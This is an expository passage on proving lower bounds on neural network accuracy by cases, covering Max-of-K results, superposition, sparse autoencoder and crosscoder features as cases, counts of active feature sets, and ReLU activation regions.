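# Using sparse features as the cases of a proof about a neural network

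## Background: proofs by cases, overlapping features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process has adjusted. People usually judge a trained network by running it on a sample of inputs and counting the mistakes. A proof about the network is stronger because it guarantees a minimum average accuracy over all the inputs in a stated set. Running the network on every input would give such a proof, but there are far too many inputs to do this for almost any network in real use. A shorter proof has to put inputs into groups and bound the network's behaviour on a whole group at once, which mathematicians call a proof by cases.

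The hard part is choosing the groups. One candidate comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers describe a layer's activations (the numbers the layer produces on an input) as a sum of *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents as directions. Only a few features are present on any one input, so listing them seems a natural way to label a case. But networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap and the features interfere with one another.

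### What counts as a proof

The form of proof at issue here comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Let $M$ be a trained network, $D$ a distribution over pairs of an input $x$ and its correct label $l$, and $f$ a scoring function, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The theorem is always

$$\bar{s} = \mathbb{E}_{(l,x)\sim D}\,[f(l, M(x))] \;\ge\; b.$$

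Its proof consists of a program $C$ and a mathematical argument $Q$. $C$ takes in the weights of any network of the given architecture and returns a number, and $Q$ proves that this number is a valid lower bound whatever the weights are. Running $C$ on one particular network produces $b$, and the whole proof is $Q$ together with the record of that run. Jason Gross, the lead author, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2025, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that $C$ is an ordinary function in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, and that $Q$ is so far a pen-and-paper argument, though one could write it in a proof assistant. The proof has a small gap in rigour because $Q$ concerns real numbers while $C$ runs on rounded ones, and Gross and colleagues leave the rounding error to future work.

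Since the weights alone take up far more room than any reasonable $Q$, the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run of $C$. This measures the work of checking the proof, not the work of finding it. The length therefore includes the operations that use a feature dictionary during checking, but not those spent training it.

Without running a network at all, one can prove that its accuracy is at least 0%, but this bound is *vacuous* because it holds for any network. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Between these extremes, running a perfect network on half the inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50%, and other fractions give a straight line of bounds that require no understanding of the network. A *compact* proof has to give a better bound than this line does for the same amount of computation.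 *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for comparing explanations of networks, treats a tight bound and a short proof as competing goals, and counts an explanation as good if it improves the best available trade-off between them.

Cases enter through $C$. Suppose the groups $S_1, \dots, S_n$ together contain every input exactly once, and $C$ finds a score $b_i$ that no input in $S_i$ falls below. Then

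$$\bar{s} \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(S_i)\, b_i,$$

where $P(S_i)$ is the probability of drawing an input from the group. For accuracy, each $b_i$ is either 1 or 0: the program shows that the network is right on the entire group, or it writes the entire group off. A different distribution changes only the weights $P(S_i)$. As Gross pointed out to Filan, somebody who cares mainly about a rare and dangerous kind of input can therefore keep the same proof strategy and reweight the cases, at the risk of a much worse bound.

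### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on a task called Max-of-K. The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63, each one a *token*, and has to output the largest. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The network is a very simple transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with one layer, one attention head and 32 dimensions. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 0.9992, and wrote 102 proof strategies to run on them.

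The proofs followed an analysis of how the trained networks work. At the last position, which holds the *query* token, the attention head computes a score for each of the four positions. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head sums what it copies from each position, weighted accordingly. A separate direct path carries the query token to the output. In the trained networks, a position's score depends almost entirely on the size of its token, and each one-step increase in size multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4. The head reliably copies the tokens it attends to, except for the smallest six or seven. The direct path and the order of the tokens have almost no effect.

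How much of this description a proof uses determines how coarse its cases can be. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof strategy | Proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic, worst cases taken fully separately | 0.349 | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic, attention matrices never multiplied out | 0.316 | $2^{21}$ |

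Brute force assumes nothing about the mechanism. Every input is its own case.

The cubic proof is so named because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Gross told Filan that this is enough computation to split inputs by three tokens: the largest, the query, and the largest of the rest. The program checks only *pure* sequences, which contain the largest token, the query token and at most one further, smaller token. The argument $Q$ then shows, roughly, that the network is right on an input if it is right on every pure sequence that can be built from the input's tokens with the same largest token and query. This holds because the head outputs a weighted average, and an average is never worse than the worst value in it. Applied naively, this idea proves an accuracy bound of only 0%, because the worst value comes from a sequence in which the largest token gets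 no attention. Most of the mathematical work goes into a relaxation that excludes such impossible weightings and still covers all the possible ones. The grouping assumes surprisingly little about the mechanism. According to Gross, one needs to know only that the network gets its answer by attending to a single token, and everything else can go into an error term.

To run in less than cubic time, the proof has to treat many third tokens together. It fixes the largest token, the query and the number of copies of the third token. For all third tokens at least a chosen gap below the largest, it uses the worst effect that copying any of them could have. Attention rises steeply with token size and hardly depends on the query, so a small token gets so little weight that its identity barely matters. The argument fails when the second-largest token is too close to the largest. The proof counts those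 inputs as mistakes even though the network nearly always gets them right, and this accounts for part of the fall to 0.702.

Another part of the loss has a more general cause. Say the quantity to bound from below is a sum $A_{ij} + B_{jk}$ and the budget allows loops over only two of the three indices at a time. Minimising the terms separately is valid, since

$$\min_{i,j} A_{ij} + \min_{j,k} B_{jk} \;\le\; \min_{i,j,k}\,(A_{ij}+B_{jk}),$$

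but the two minima on the left may use different values of $j$, a combination that no real input contains. If $B$ varies a lot with $j$ and only slightly with $k$, one can first move its average over $k$ into the first term and minimise afterwards. That one rearrangement, which Gross and colleagues call the mean+diff trick, lifts the bound from 0.349 to 0.702 at the same rounded cost. It is worth remembering when features replace tokens, because a proof that bounds features one at a time can also add up worst cases that never occur together.

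The gain over brute force becomes enormous on larger inputs. For the largest of twenty numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, some $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3, whereas the cubic proof gives a bound of 88.4% in under two minutes. Bounds also tend to be tighter when the explanation fits the network better. Several strategies replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest component, and among proofs of the same kind, the bound is tighter for networks in which that component dominates more, though the correlation is loose ($R^2$ of 0.41 where it is clearest). Across all the strategies together, proofs that use more understanding tend to give looser bounds, because they are also shorter and compression loses information. The loss is greatest for the shortest proofs, since small errors that look like noise accumulate in the worst case.

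The method therefore works on a toy model. Its cases are combinations of tokens visible in the input, and people designed each grouping by hand after working out the model's algorithm. Even in this model, inputs with different largest tokens always had to be separate cases, because nothing in the input format relates one token to another. A language model's input is a long text drawn from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens. Grouping such texts by a few of their tokens would miss nearly everything that matters about them, so the cases would have to come from inside the network.

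### Features that share dimensions

The usual account of a network's interior treats a feature as a direction. If a layer has $d$ dimensions and the network represents $m$ features there, the activation vector is

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, w_i + r,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, taken here to have length 1, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $r$ is whatever the features leave out. The $f_i$ may depend on the input in complicated ways. Only the step from features to activations is linear.

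At most $d$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. A network can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions ($m$ much larger than $d$) if it allows some overlap between their directions. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced it by training small networks to pass five artificial features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Rare features are rarely active at the same time, so overlap between them adds little error on average. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is very unclear what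 generalises from toy networks to real ones.

The cost of overlap appears when something reads a feature back. The simplest readout takes the inner product of the activations with the feature's own direction:

$$\langle w_i, x\rangle \;=\; f_i \;+\; \sum_{j\neq i} f_j\,\langle w_i, w_j\rangle \;+\; \langle w_i, r\rangle .$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is the *interference*, to which every other active feature contributes in proportion to its strength and its overlap with $w_i$. The last term comes from the unexplained remainder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, splits the readout in this way and works through a small example that shows the interference.

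Three features can be represented in a plane by three arrows of length 1, each at 120° to the other two, so that any two have inner product $-\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is present, with strength $t$, the three readouts are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readouts, so recovery is exact. If the first two features are present together, each with strength $t$, each of their readouts is $t - t/2 = t/2$, half the true value. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no features.

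In the pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72° apart and have an inner product of about 0.31, so a single feature of strength 1 produces a readout of about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours even when they are absent. A plain ReLU does not remove this positive interference, so the readout also needs a threshold.

In both pictures the size of the error depends on *which* features are present together. This is the best reason to use sets of features as cases, because each set determines which overlaps can contribute. Average error and worst-case error also differ in both pictures. Shi and colleagues take two features stored in a single dimension as opposite directions, each present independently with probability $p$. A ReLU readout fails only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$ that is one input in ten thousand, which would hardly affect ordinary training.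 A proof by cases could also allow for these failures by scoring the bad combination as zero, which lowers the bound by $p^2$, but only if the proof can establish how rare the combination is.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

In the toy networks the directions $w_i$ are there to inspect. In a trained language model nobody knows them in advance, and researchers estimate them with a second, smaller network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In the version of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an *encoder* turns an activation vector $x$ into one nonnegative number per latent, and a *decoder* turns those numbers back into an approximation of $x$:

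$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\rm enc}(x - b_{\rm dec}) + b_{\rm enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\rm dec}\, f(x) + b_{\rm dec}.$$

A *latent* is one learned unit of the SAE. Column $i$ of $W_{\rm dec}$ is the direction of latent $i$, a guess at some feature's $w_i$, and the two vectors $b$ are constant offsets. Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_i f_i(x)$, which pushes most latents to zero on any token. The latents that stay above zero form the token's *active set*. The error vector $r = x - \hat{x}$ is the *residual*.

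Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP, the part of a transformer layer that applies a nonlinear function neuron by neuron. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. Under superposition, the layer holds more features than neurons, so the decoder needs more columns than the layer has dimensions. Infinitely many combinations of those columns then add up to the same $x$, and the sparsity requirement is needed to select one. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance, so the encoder computes an approximation in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in using this weaker method, since a stronger one might find features that the network itself cannot access.

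The source of the latent values hardly matters for a proof, because a checker can decode any list of values, even wrong ones, and measure the residual between the result and the true activations. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) takes this approach and leaves the encoder's computation out of the proof. If the encoder is bad, the bound is still valid, but it is weak because the residual is large.

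An SAE describes one layer, while a proof has to get from the input to the output. With a separate SAE at each layer, the cases at one layer would bear no stated relation to the cases at the next. The crosscoder removes this problem by construction. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, gave it one set of latents for all layers, with an encoder and a decoder for each layer $l$. Writing $a^l(x)$ for the activations of layer $l$ on input $x$,

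$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W^{l}_{\rm enc}\, a^{l}(x) + b_{\rm enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\,l}(x) = W^{l}_{\rm dec}\, f(x) + b^{l}_{\rm dec}.$$

The training loss is the sum of the squared errors at all the layers plus a sparsity penalty that weights each latent's activation by the summed lengths of its decoder directions. Each layer now has its own residual, and a latent can have a different decoder direction at each layer.

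Lindsey and colleagues had a different motive, which was to avoid duplication. Many features persist through a network once an early layer has computed them, and separate SAEs learn them again at every layer. In their illustration, two features combine a few layers later into a third, and all three then persist. Layer-by-layer SAEs need 13 latents to describe this, while an ideal crosscoder needs three. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, though it took about twice the training compute to reach a given loss.

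*fmxcoders*, a 2026 paper, reports that in standard crosscoders only one or two layers, on average, effectively drive each latent's activation, even though the decoder's directions have similar lengths at all layers. This is evidence against interpreting a latent as a single property that the network carries through all its layers. It matters less for a proof, which needs the shared latent values to reconstruct every layer but does not depend on how the encoder computed them.

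### Each feature as a case

In his conversation with Filan, Gross connected the two lines of work. He said that a proof starts with case analysis, and that each feature in a crosscoder "in some sense corresponds to a case". The proof he sketched would store the latent values for every data point. Decoding them at the last layer lets one compute the accuracy the network would have if the crosscoder were perfect. They are also decoded at the first layer, where the distance between the result and the real input is the starting error. The final step is to bound how much the real network can differ from the idealised one, given that starting error.

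Doing the last step separately for each data point would take no less computation than running the network. The proof saves computation by sending each latent's direction through the network on its own and then bounding how much the latents affect one another. Doing this for pairs of latents takes about $m^2$ runs of the network for a dictionary of $m$ latents, regardless of the size of the dataset.

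In Max-of-K, every input belonged to exactly one case. Latents do not divide up the inputs like that, because a token with twenty active latents falls under all twenty, and what the network does with it may depend on the combination. Gross said that one could in theory treat each latent separately and add up the errors, but he expected the result to be horrendous. Treating latents in pairs gives a better result, and triples a better one still, but each step makes the proof longer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* used pairs and obtained bounds that were informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole network.

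Whether the proposal can work therefore depends on how many combinations of active features a proof has to cover and how large the interference can be within each combination. Grouping many combinations into one case reduces the number of cases, but the bound for that case then has to hold for the worst overlap among all of them.

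## Deciding what one case covers and counting the cases

Two tokens with the same active latents can lead a network to different outputs. The latents may be much stronger on one token than on the other, or the dictionary may reconstruct one token's activations badly. A case built from features therefore has to specify more than which latents are active.

### What one case contains

Take one layer, let $w_i$ be the decoder direction of latent $i$ there, and ignore the decoder's constant offset. A *feature case* consists of an active set $S$, an interval $[\ell_i, u_i]$ for the value of each latent in $S$, and a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the residual. It covers every activation vector $a$ for which there are values $f_i$ with

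$$\Big\| a - \sum_{i\in S} f_i\, w_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell_i \le f_i \le u_i \ \text{ for each } i \in S.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the case is a slanted box whose edges run along the chosen directions. A positive $\varepsilon$ thickens the box in every direction.

A proof needs the upper limits $u_i$ to bound interference, which grows with the strength of the features that cause it, and it needs $\varepsilon$ to bound the part of the activations that the dictionary misses. It can do without the lower limits, which ensure that each feature is present. If they are all zero, the case for $S$ also covers every subset of $S$, so the cases with exactly $k$ latents cover all combinations of at most $k$. But then the bound must also hold when any of those features is absent, so the proof can't use arguments such as "this feature is present, so the network attends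 to it".

Narrower intervals give tighter bounds but more cases. With 20 latents in the active set, halving every interval turns one case into $2^{20}$, or about a million. The proof in *Interactions between crosscoder features* stores exact values for every data point, so each interval is a single number.

The condition requires only that *some* values $f_i$ work, so the checker need not trust the encoder or even run it. Decoding 20 active latents into 768 dimensions, the sizes in that experiment, takes about 15,000 multiplications. The encoder would multiply by a full 1,536 by 768 matrix for every layer, which takes about 77 times as many multiplications per layer. It also needs the activations at all those layers, and computing them means running the network, which the proof is meant to avoid. *Interactions between crosscoder features* therefore treats the latent values as given. It checks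 the distance between the decoded and actual activations only at the first layer, where the activation vector is the network's input. The distances at later layers follow from the rest of the proof.

### When the cases add up to a proof

The cases must cover every input the theorem applies to. This is easy for accuracy, because any inputs the other cases miss can go into a leftover case with a score of 0. But a loss can be arbitrarily large, so the proof needs an upper bound on the loss for leftover inputs before it can include them in the average.

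The bound for a case must hold for every vector in the thickened box, even though most of them never arise from any text. Running the network on a sample of tokens from the case proves nothing about the rest of the case. Gross and colleagues meet this requirement with *pessimal ablation*, which sets everything the explanation doesn't specify to the values that hurt performance most.

A bound on accuracy also depends on the correct answer for each input. In the task of finding the largest of four numbers, all the inputs in a case had the same largest number, so they had the same correct answer. But two texts with the same active latents can continue with different words. The proof then has to either bound the network's output over the whole case and compare that bound with each text's own next word, or split the case further.

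Finally, the proof must weight the cases correctly. The sum $\sum_i P(S_i)\,b_i$ is a valid bound only if no input counts twice, and feature cases can overlap. Elhage and colleagues point out that when too many features are active for the available dimensions, one activation vector can have several possible reconstructions. The checker would accept each of them. Suppose that two cases each have a score of 1 and contain 60% of the inputs, with 20% of the inputs in both. Adding their weights would give an accuracy bound of 120%. The proof can avoid this by putting the cases in a fixed order and counting each input only in the first case that accepts it.

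On a dataset, the weights are counts. For a wider distribution, the exact probabilities are usually unknown, but underestimates are enough if no score is negative. But if the underestimates come from a random sample, the conclusion holds only with high probability.

### A dataset, every combination, or every input

The number of cases depends mainly on which activations the theorem covers. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) make this choice explicit in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, where they say a readout recovers a feature on a stated set of inputs if its error stays below a tolerance for every input in that set. A proof that uses features as cases must also state which activations it covers, and there are three natural choices.

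The kind of theorem that takes the least work to prove covers *the tokens of a fixed dataset*. A dataset of $N$ tokens contains at most $N$ different active sets, however large the dictionary is. Gemma Scope, for example, is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained the versions with 16,384 latents on 4 billion tokens, so at most 4 billion active sets, or about $2^{32}$, can have occurred during that training. The actual number may be much smaller, but finding it requires measurement. The proof in *Interactions between crosscoder features* is of this kind. Such a theorem guarantees nothing about text outside the dataset.

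A wider theorem covers every combination of at most $k$ latents, with each value in a fixed interval. Garg and colleagues mostly work with this set of combinations, using values between $-1$ and $1$. The set includes combinations that nobody has observed and many that no text could produce.

A guarantee for any one combination of features is weaker than a guarantee for all combinations together. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that for any one set of $k$ features, chosen in advance, a simple linear readout is accurate with high probability. The probability is over random draws of the feature directions, the strengths and the noise. In a trained network the directions are already fixed, and the theorem doesn't identify the sets for which the readout fails. Covering all the sets by adding up their failure probabilities would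 require each probability to be smaller than one divided by the number of sets. Vompa distinguishes the two kinds of guarantee, and the one for all combinations needs many more dimensions.

The most ambitious theorem covers *every possible input*, which requires more than proving the claim about sparse combinations. Some text might activate more than $k$ latents, or leave a residual larger than $\varepsilon$, and then none of the sparse cases would contain it. The proof would have to show that no such text exists, or else put such texts in the leftover case and show that they are rare. In the task with four numbers, one could tell an input's case from its tokens, but for a feature case in the middle of a network, one has to run the earlier layers. Covering all texts without running those layers on each one therefore takes a separate theorem about what the layers can produce.

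### Counting the active sets

To form an active set of size $k$ from $m$ latents, pick the latents one after another. There are $m$ choices, then $m-1$, and so on, and each set turns up once for every order in which one could have picked its members. The number of sets is therefore

$$\binom{m}{k} = \frac{m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1)}{k!}.$$

Two ratios show how fast this grows:

$$\frac{\binom{m}{k+1}}{\binom{m}{k}} = \frac{m-k}{k+1}, \qquad\qquad \frac{\binom{2m}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{2m-i}{m-i} \approx 2^k .$$

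Every factor in the product is 2 or slightly more, so doubling the dictionary multiplies the count by a little over $2^k$.

The crosscoder in *Interactions between crosscoder features* has 1,536 latents, of which 20 are active on an average token. The formula therefore gives about $2^{211.5}/2^{61.1} = 2^{150.4}$ possible active sets, where the denominator is $20!$. That is more than the $2^{148}$ operations that brute force would need for the task of finding the largest of twenty numbers, and each set would still need its own bound. One more active latent would multiply the count by $1516/21$, or about 72, and doubling the dictionary to 3,072 latents would multiply it by about 1.1 million.

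This is a small dictionary for a small model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models, many of them with "16k" latents and a target of 100 active ones. If 16k means 16,384, the number of possible sets of 100 active latents is $16384 \times 16383 \times \cdots \times 16285$, or about $2^{1399.6}$, divided by $100!$, or about $2^{524.8}$. This gives about $2^{875}$ sets. Allowing one more active latent would multiply the count by about 161. The release also includes a sparser setting with 10 active latents and wider dictionaries with 256k latents.

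| Latents ($m$) | Active ($k$) | Active sets of size $k$ | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 20 | $2^{150}$ | 1.18 million | 603 million |
| 16,384 | 10 | $2^{118}$ | 134 million | 733 billion |
| 16,384 | 100 | $2^{875}$ | 134 million | 733 billion |
| 262,144 | 100 | $2^{1275}$ | 34.4 billion | 3.0 quadrillion |

Including the smaller sets hardly changes these numbers (it adds 1.3% in the first row), but using the wrong $k$ changes them a great deal. A theorem about all combinations of at most $k$ latents needs the maximum number of active latents, and every $k$ in the table is a mean or a target for the mean. The crosscoder uses BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of tokens. This lets complex samples have more active latents and simple ones fewer, while the mean stays fixed (*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). The SAEs in both Gemma Scope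 releases have a learned threshold for each latent, so their number of active latents varies too. McDougall and colleagues add a training penalty that grows with the squared distance from the target, which pulls tokens towards 100 active latents but doesn't set a maximum. If a single token in the crosscoder example had 40 active latents, the theorem would have to cover more than $2^{263}$ sets. A plain TopK SAE does have a maximum, because it sets all but the $K$ strongest latents to zero on each token.

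The counts are also for a single token. An attention layer combines information from many positions, so a case that determines its output must describe the activations at every position it uses. With just two positions, the crosscoder's $2^{150}$ sets become about $2^{301}$ combinations.

However, the formula counts every set of latents, including sets that may never occur. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives a similar assumption from the training objective of BatchTopK SAEs, which corresponds to a prior under which all sets of a given number of active latents are equally likely. Features of language are not independent in this way, so the binomial count is an upper bound on the number of cases a proof about real text might need.

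### Cases made of one, two or three latents

There are $m$ single latents, $m(m-1)/2$ pairs and $m(m-1)(m-2)/6$ triples. These numbers grow as $m$, $m^2$ and $m^3$ and do not depend on $k$, so a proof that works with pairs looks much more feasible than one that works with full active sets. But a pair is not a case in the sense defined above, since a token with 20 active latents contains 190 pairs and one with 100 contains 4,950. A bound for a pair is a lemma about two latents, and a further argument has to combine many such lemmas into a bound for the token.

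To see what that argument needs, let $F(T)$ be some quantity the proof cares about, such as the output of one neuron, when only the latents in $T$ are switched on and the rest are zero. For a full active set $S$,

$$F(S) = F(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i + \sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in S}} \Delta_{ij} + R(S),$$

where $\Delta_i = F(\{i\}) - F(\varnothing)$ is the effect of one latent alone and $\Delta_{ij} = F(\{i,j\}) - F(\{i\}) - F(\{j\}) + F(\varnothing)$ is what two latents do together beyond their separate effects. $R(S)$ is everything else, namely the joint effects of three or more. Pairs can stand in for full active sets if the proof bounds each $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_{ij}$ over the whole of the relevant intervals, and also bounds $R(S)$ for every set in the theorem without going through the sets one by one. The sum must remain useful as well. If each pair term is uncertain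 by $\eta$, the total for a token with 100 active latents can be uncertain by $4950\,\eta$.

For some parts of a network $R(S)$ is exactly zero. A linear readout is a sum of contributions from single latents, so even the pair terms vanish. The score that an attention head gives to a position, before the softmax, is the inner product of a query vector and a key vector, each of which is linear in the activations at its own position. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses this to write the part of the score that depends on the latents at both positions as

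$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} f_i^{\text{query}}\, f_j^{\text{key}}\, \big\langle W_Q w_i,\; W_K w_j \big\rangle ,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. The other parts involve the average activations at a position and are simpler. One table of inner products for each head then gives the scores for all combinations of latents. A latent plays a different role as query and as key, so the table has $m^2$ entries, or 2.36 million for 1,536 latents. In an example text, one query–key pair stood out far above the rest, which suggests that a small part of the table might do most of the work. The formula is exact only for the decoded activations, so the residual needs its own bound, and the softmax that follows is not a sum over pairs.

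ReLU neurons can break the scheme completely. Consider a neuron with output

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 + f_3 - 2)$$

and latents that are either 0 or 1. Any one latent gives an output of 0, and so does any pair. All the terms $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_{ij}$ are therefore zero, yet the output is 1 when all three latents are on. A table of triples would catch this, but a neuron that fires only when four latents are on together would defeat that table in the same way. So the size of a table of pairs says nothing about whether pairs are enough. That depends on the network's weights, and the proof has to establish it.

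*Interactions between crosscoder features* also measures pairs with the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, a standard way of dividing a function's value among its inputs and their combinations. Computing the index exactly takes time exponential in the number of active latents, since 20 latents have about a million subsets. When the index stops at pairs, it assigns all higher-order effects to the pair terms by averaging over which other latents are already on. A pair's value then depends on the other latents active on the token, so it can't be computed once and reused everywhere. The index can measure interactions, but it doesn't supply the lemmas that a proof of length $m^2$ would need.

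### Two geometries worked by hand

The smallest example of superposition has two features in one dimension, with directions $+1$ and $-1$. If their strengths are $f_1$ and $f_2$, both between 0 and 1, the activation is $a = f_1 - f_2$. The readouts are $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ for feature 1 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$ for feature 2. The two features have four possible active sets.

| Active features | Activation | Readouts | Error in each readout |
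|---|---|---|---|
| none | $0$ | $0,\ 0$ | none |
| 1 | $f_1$ | $f_1,\ 0$ | none |
| 2 | $-f_2$ | $0,\ f_2$ | none |
| 1 and 2, with $f_1 \ge f_2$ | $f_1 - f_2$ | $f_1 - f_2,\ 0$ | $f_2$ |

The ReLU is essential because without it, feature 1 alone would produce a readout of $-f_1$ for feature 2. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

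In the last row the error equals the weaker of the two strengths, so it can be as large as 1 over the full intervals. Narrower intervals help when the strengths are unequal. For example, if $f_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1 and $f_2$ between 0 and 0.1, the error is at most 0.1. Narrower intervals do not help when the strengths are equal, because then $a = 0$, just as when both features are absent. Any decoder gives a single answer for $a = 0$, so it is wrong by at least $t/2$ either when both features are absent or when both have strength $t$. Once there is a residual, the same problem arises for strengths that are merely close, because the case with no active features covers every $a$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

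Trained networks produce this arrangement. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained SAEs on a toy model in which several pairs of features had almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of $-0.9999$ for one pair. A single latent matched both features of that pair, but it fired every time one of them was present and never for the other. Five such pairs, across two SAEs, accounted for every feature whose matching latent had no causal effect. If the encoder's output decided the cases, the matching latent would never indicate the second feature. A checker that only decodes can accept a negative value for the latent if the case's interval allows one.

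The earlier example of three directions at 120° in a plane is similar, with one difference. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activations unchanged. For example, strengths of 3, 2 and 1 give the same vector as 2, 1 and 0. Only the amount that all three features share is lost, so nothing is lost if at least one feature is absent.

The simple ReLU readout, which is exact for one active feature, gave only half the true values for two equal ones. That error is the fault of the readout, since the activations still contain the answer. Writing $r_i$ for the three readouts before the ReLU, the formula

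$$f_i = \tfrac{2}{3}\big(r_i - \min_j r_j\big)$$

recovers all the strengths whenever at least one feature is absent. For strengths 2, 1 and 0 the readouts are $1.5$, $0$ and $-1.5$, and the formula returns 2, 1 and 0. Whether a real network benefits from this depends on what its next layer computes, so for these cases a proof has to bound that layer and not the simple readout.

Three features of equal strength $t$ cancel whatever $t$ is. Cutting the interval for $t$ into a thousand cases would not help, because every one would contain the same vector as the case with no active features. If the later layers receive nothing else, the network's output is the same in all of these cases. A proof can bound that output, but it cannot show that the output is right in two cases that need different answers, because the network gets one of them wrong. The proof then has to give up one of the two cases,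 which weakens the final bound by that case's probability.

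## Choosing between ReLU activation patterns and sets of active features

A feature case limits where a layer's activations can lie, but their effect on the rest of the network depends on the neurons that receive them. An older kind of proof by cases groups inputs by which neurons they switch on. Gross mentioned it to Filan as another example of case analysis, explaining that methods that push a range of inputs through a network break the problem into cases whenever they reach a nonlinearity.

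### Fixing which neurons are on

A ReLU neuron is *on* if the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant, is positive, and it then outputs that number. Otherwise it is *off* and outputs 0. Both behaviours are linear, so a ReLU network becomes a linear function once one fixes the state of every neuron. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write this function out. Let $D_l$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer $l$ that is on and a 0 for each that is off. With two hidden layers, the output is

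$$\eta(x) = w\,D_2\big(W_1 D_1(W_0\, x + c_0) + c_1\big) + c_2,$$

where $W_0$, $W_1$ and $w$ are the weights and the $c$'s are the constants. The formula stays the same until some neuron changes state.

An input's *activation pattern* is the list of all the neurons' states, and the inputs that share a pattern form an *activation region*. Each neuron's state puts one linear inequality on the input, so a region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves this for any network whose neurons apply piecewise linear functions.

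Sudjianto and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and hidden layers of two and four neurons. Six neurons have $2^6 = 64$ possible activation patterns. The two neurons of the first layer cut the square of inputs into four parts, and the second layer cuts these into 11, 5, 5 and 1 regions. The last part stays whole because both first-layer neurons are off there, so the second layer receives the same values everywhere in it. This gives 22 regions, each with its own pattern, so the other 42 patterns never occur.

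An activation region is an ideal case for a proof because the network computes one known linear function on it. The region is a polytope, so linear programming can find the function's exact minimum there, with no error terms to add up. But a region can be tiny, and a case that contains only one input saves no work over running the network on that input. Sudjianto and colleagues describe regions that hold a single training example as a critical issue in networks with far more parameters than they need.

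### Splitting only on undecided neurons

Programs that verify neural networks avoid checking the activation patterns one by one, and the best of them use *branch and bound*. The user supplies a property to prove, such as the label staying the same, and a region of inputs, such as all images whose pixels differ from a given photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. The program first computes a range for every neuron's sum over the whole region. If the range lies entirely above or entirely below zero, the neuron is *stable*, and the program can treat it as linear. Otherwise the neuron is *undecided*, and the program encloses its ReLU between two linear functions, which gives a valid but loose bound on the output.

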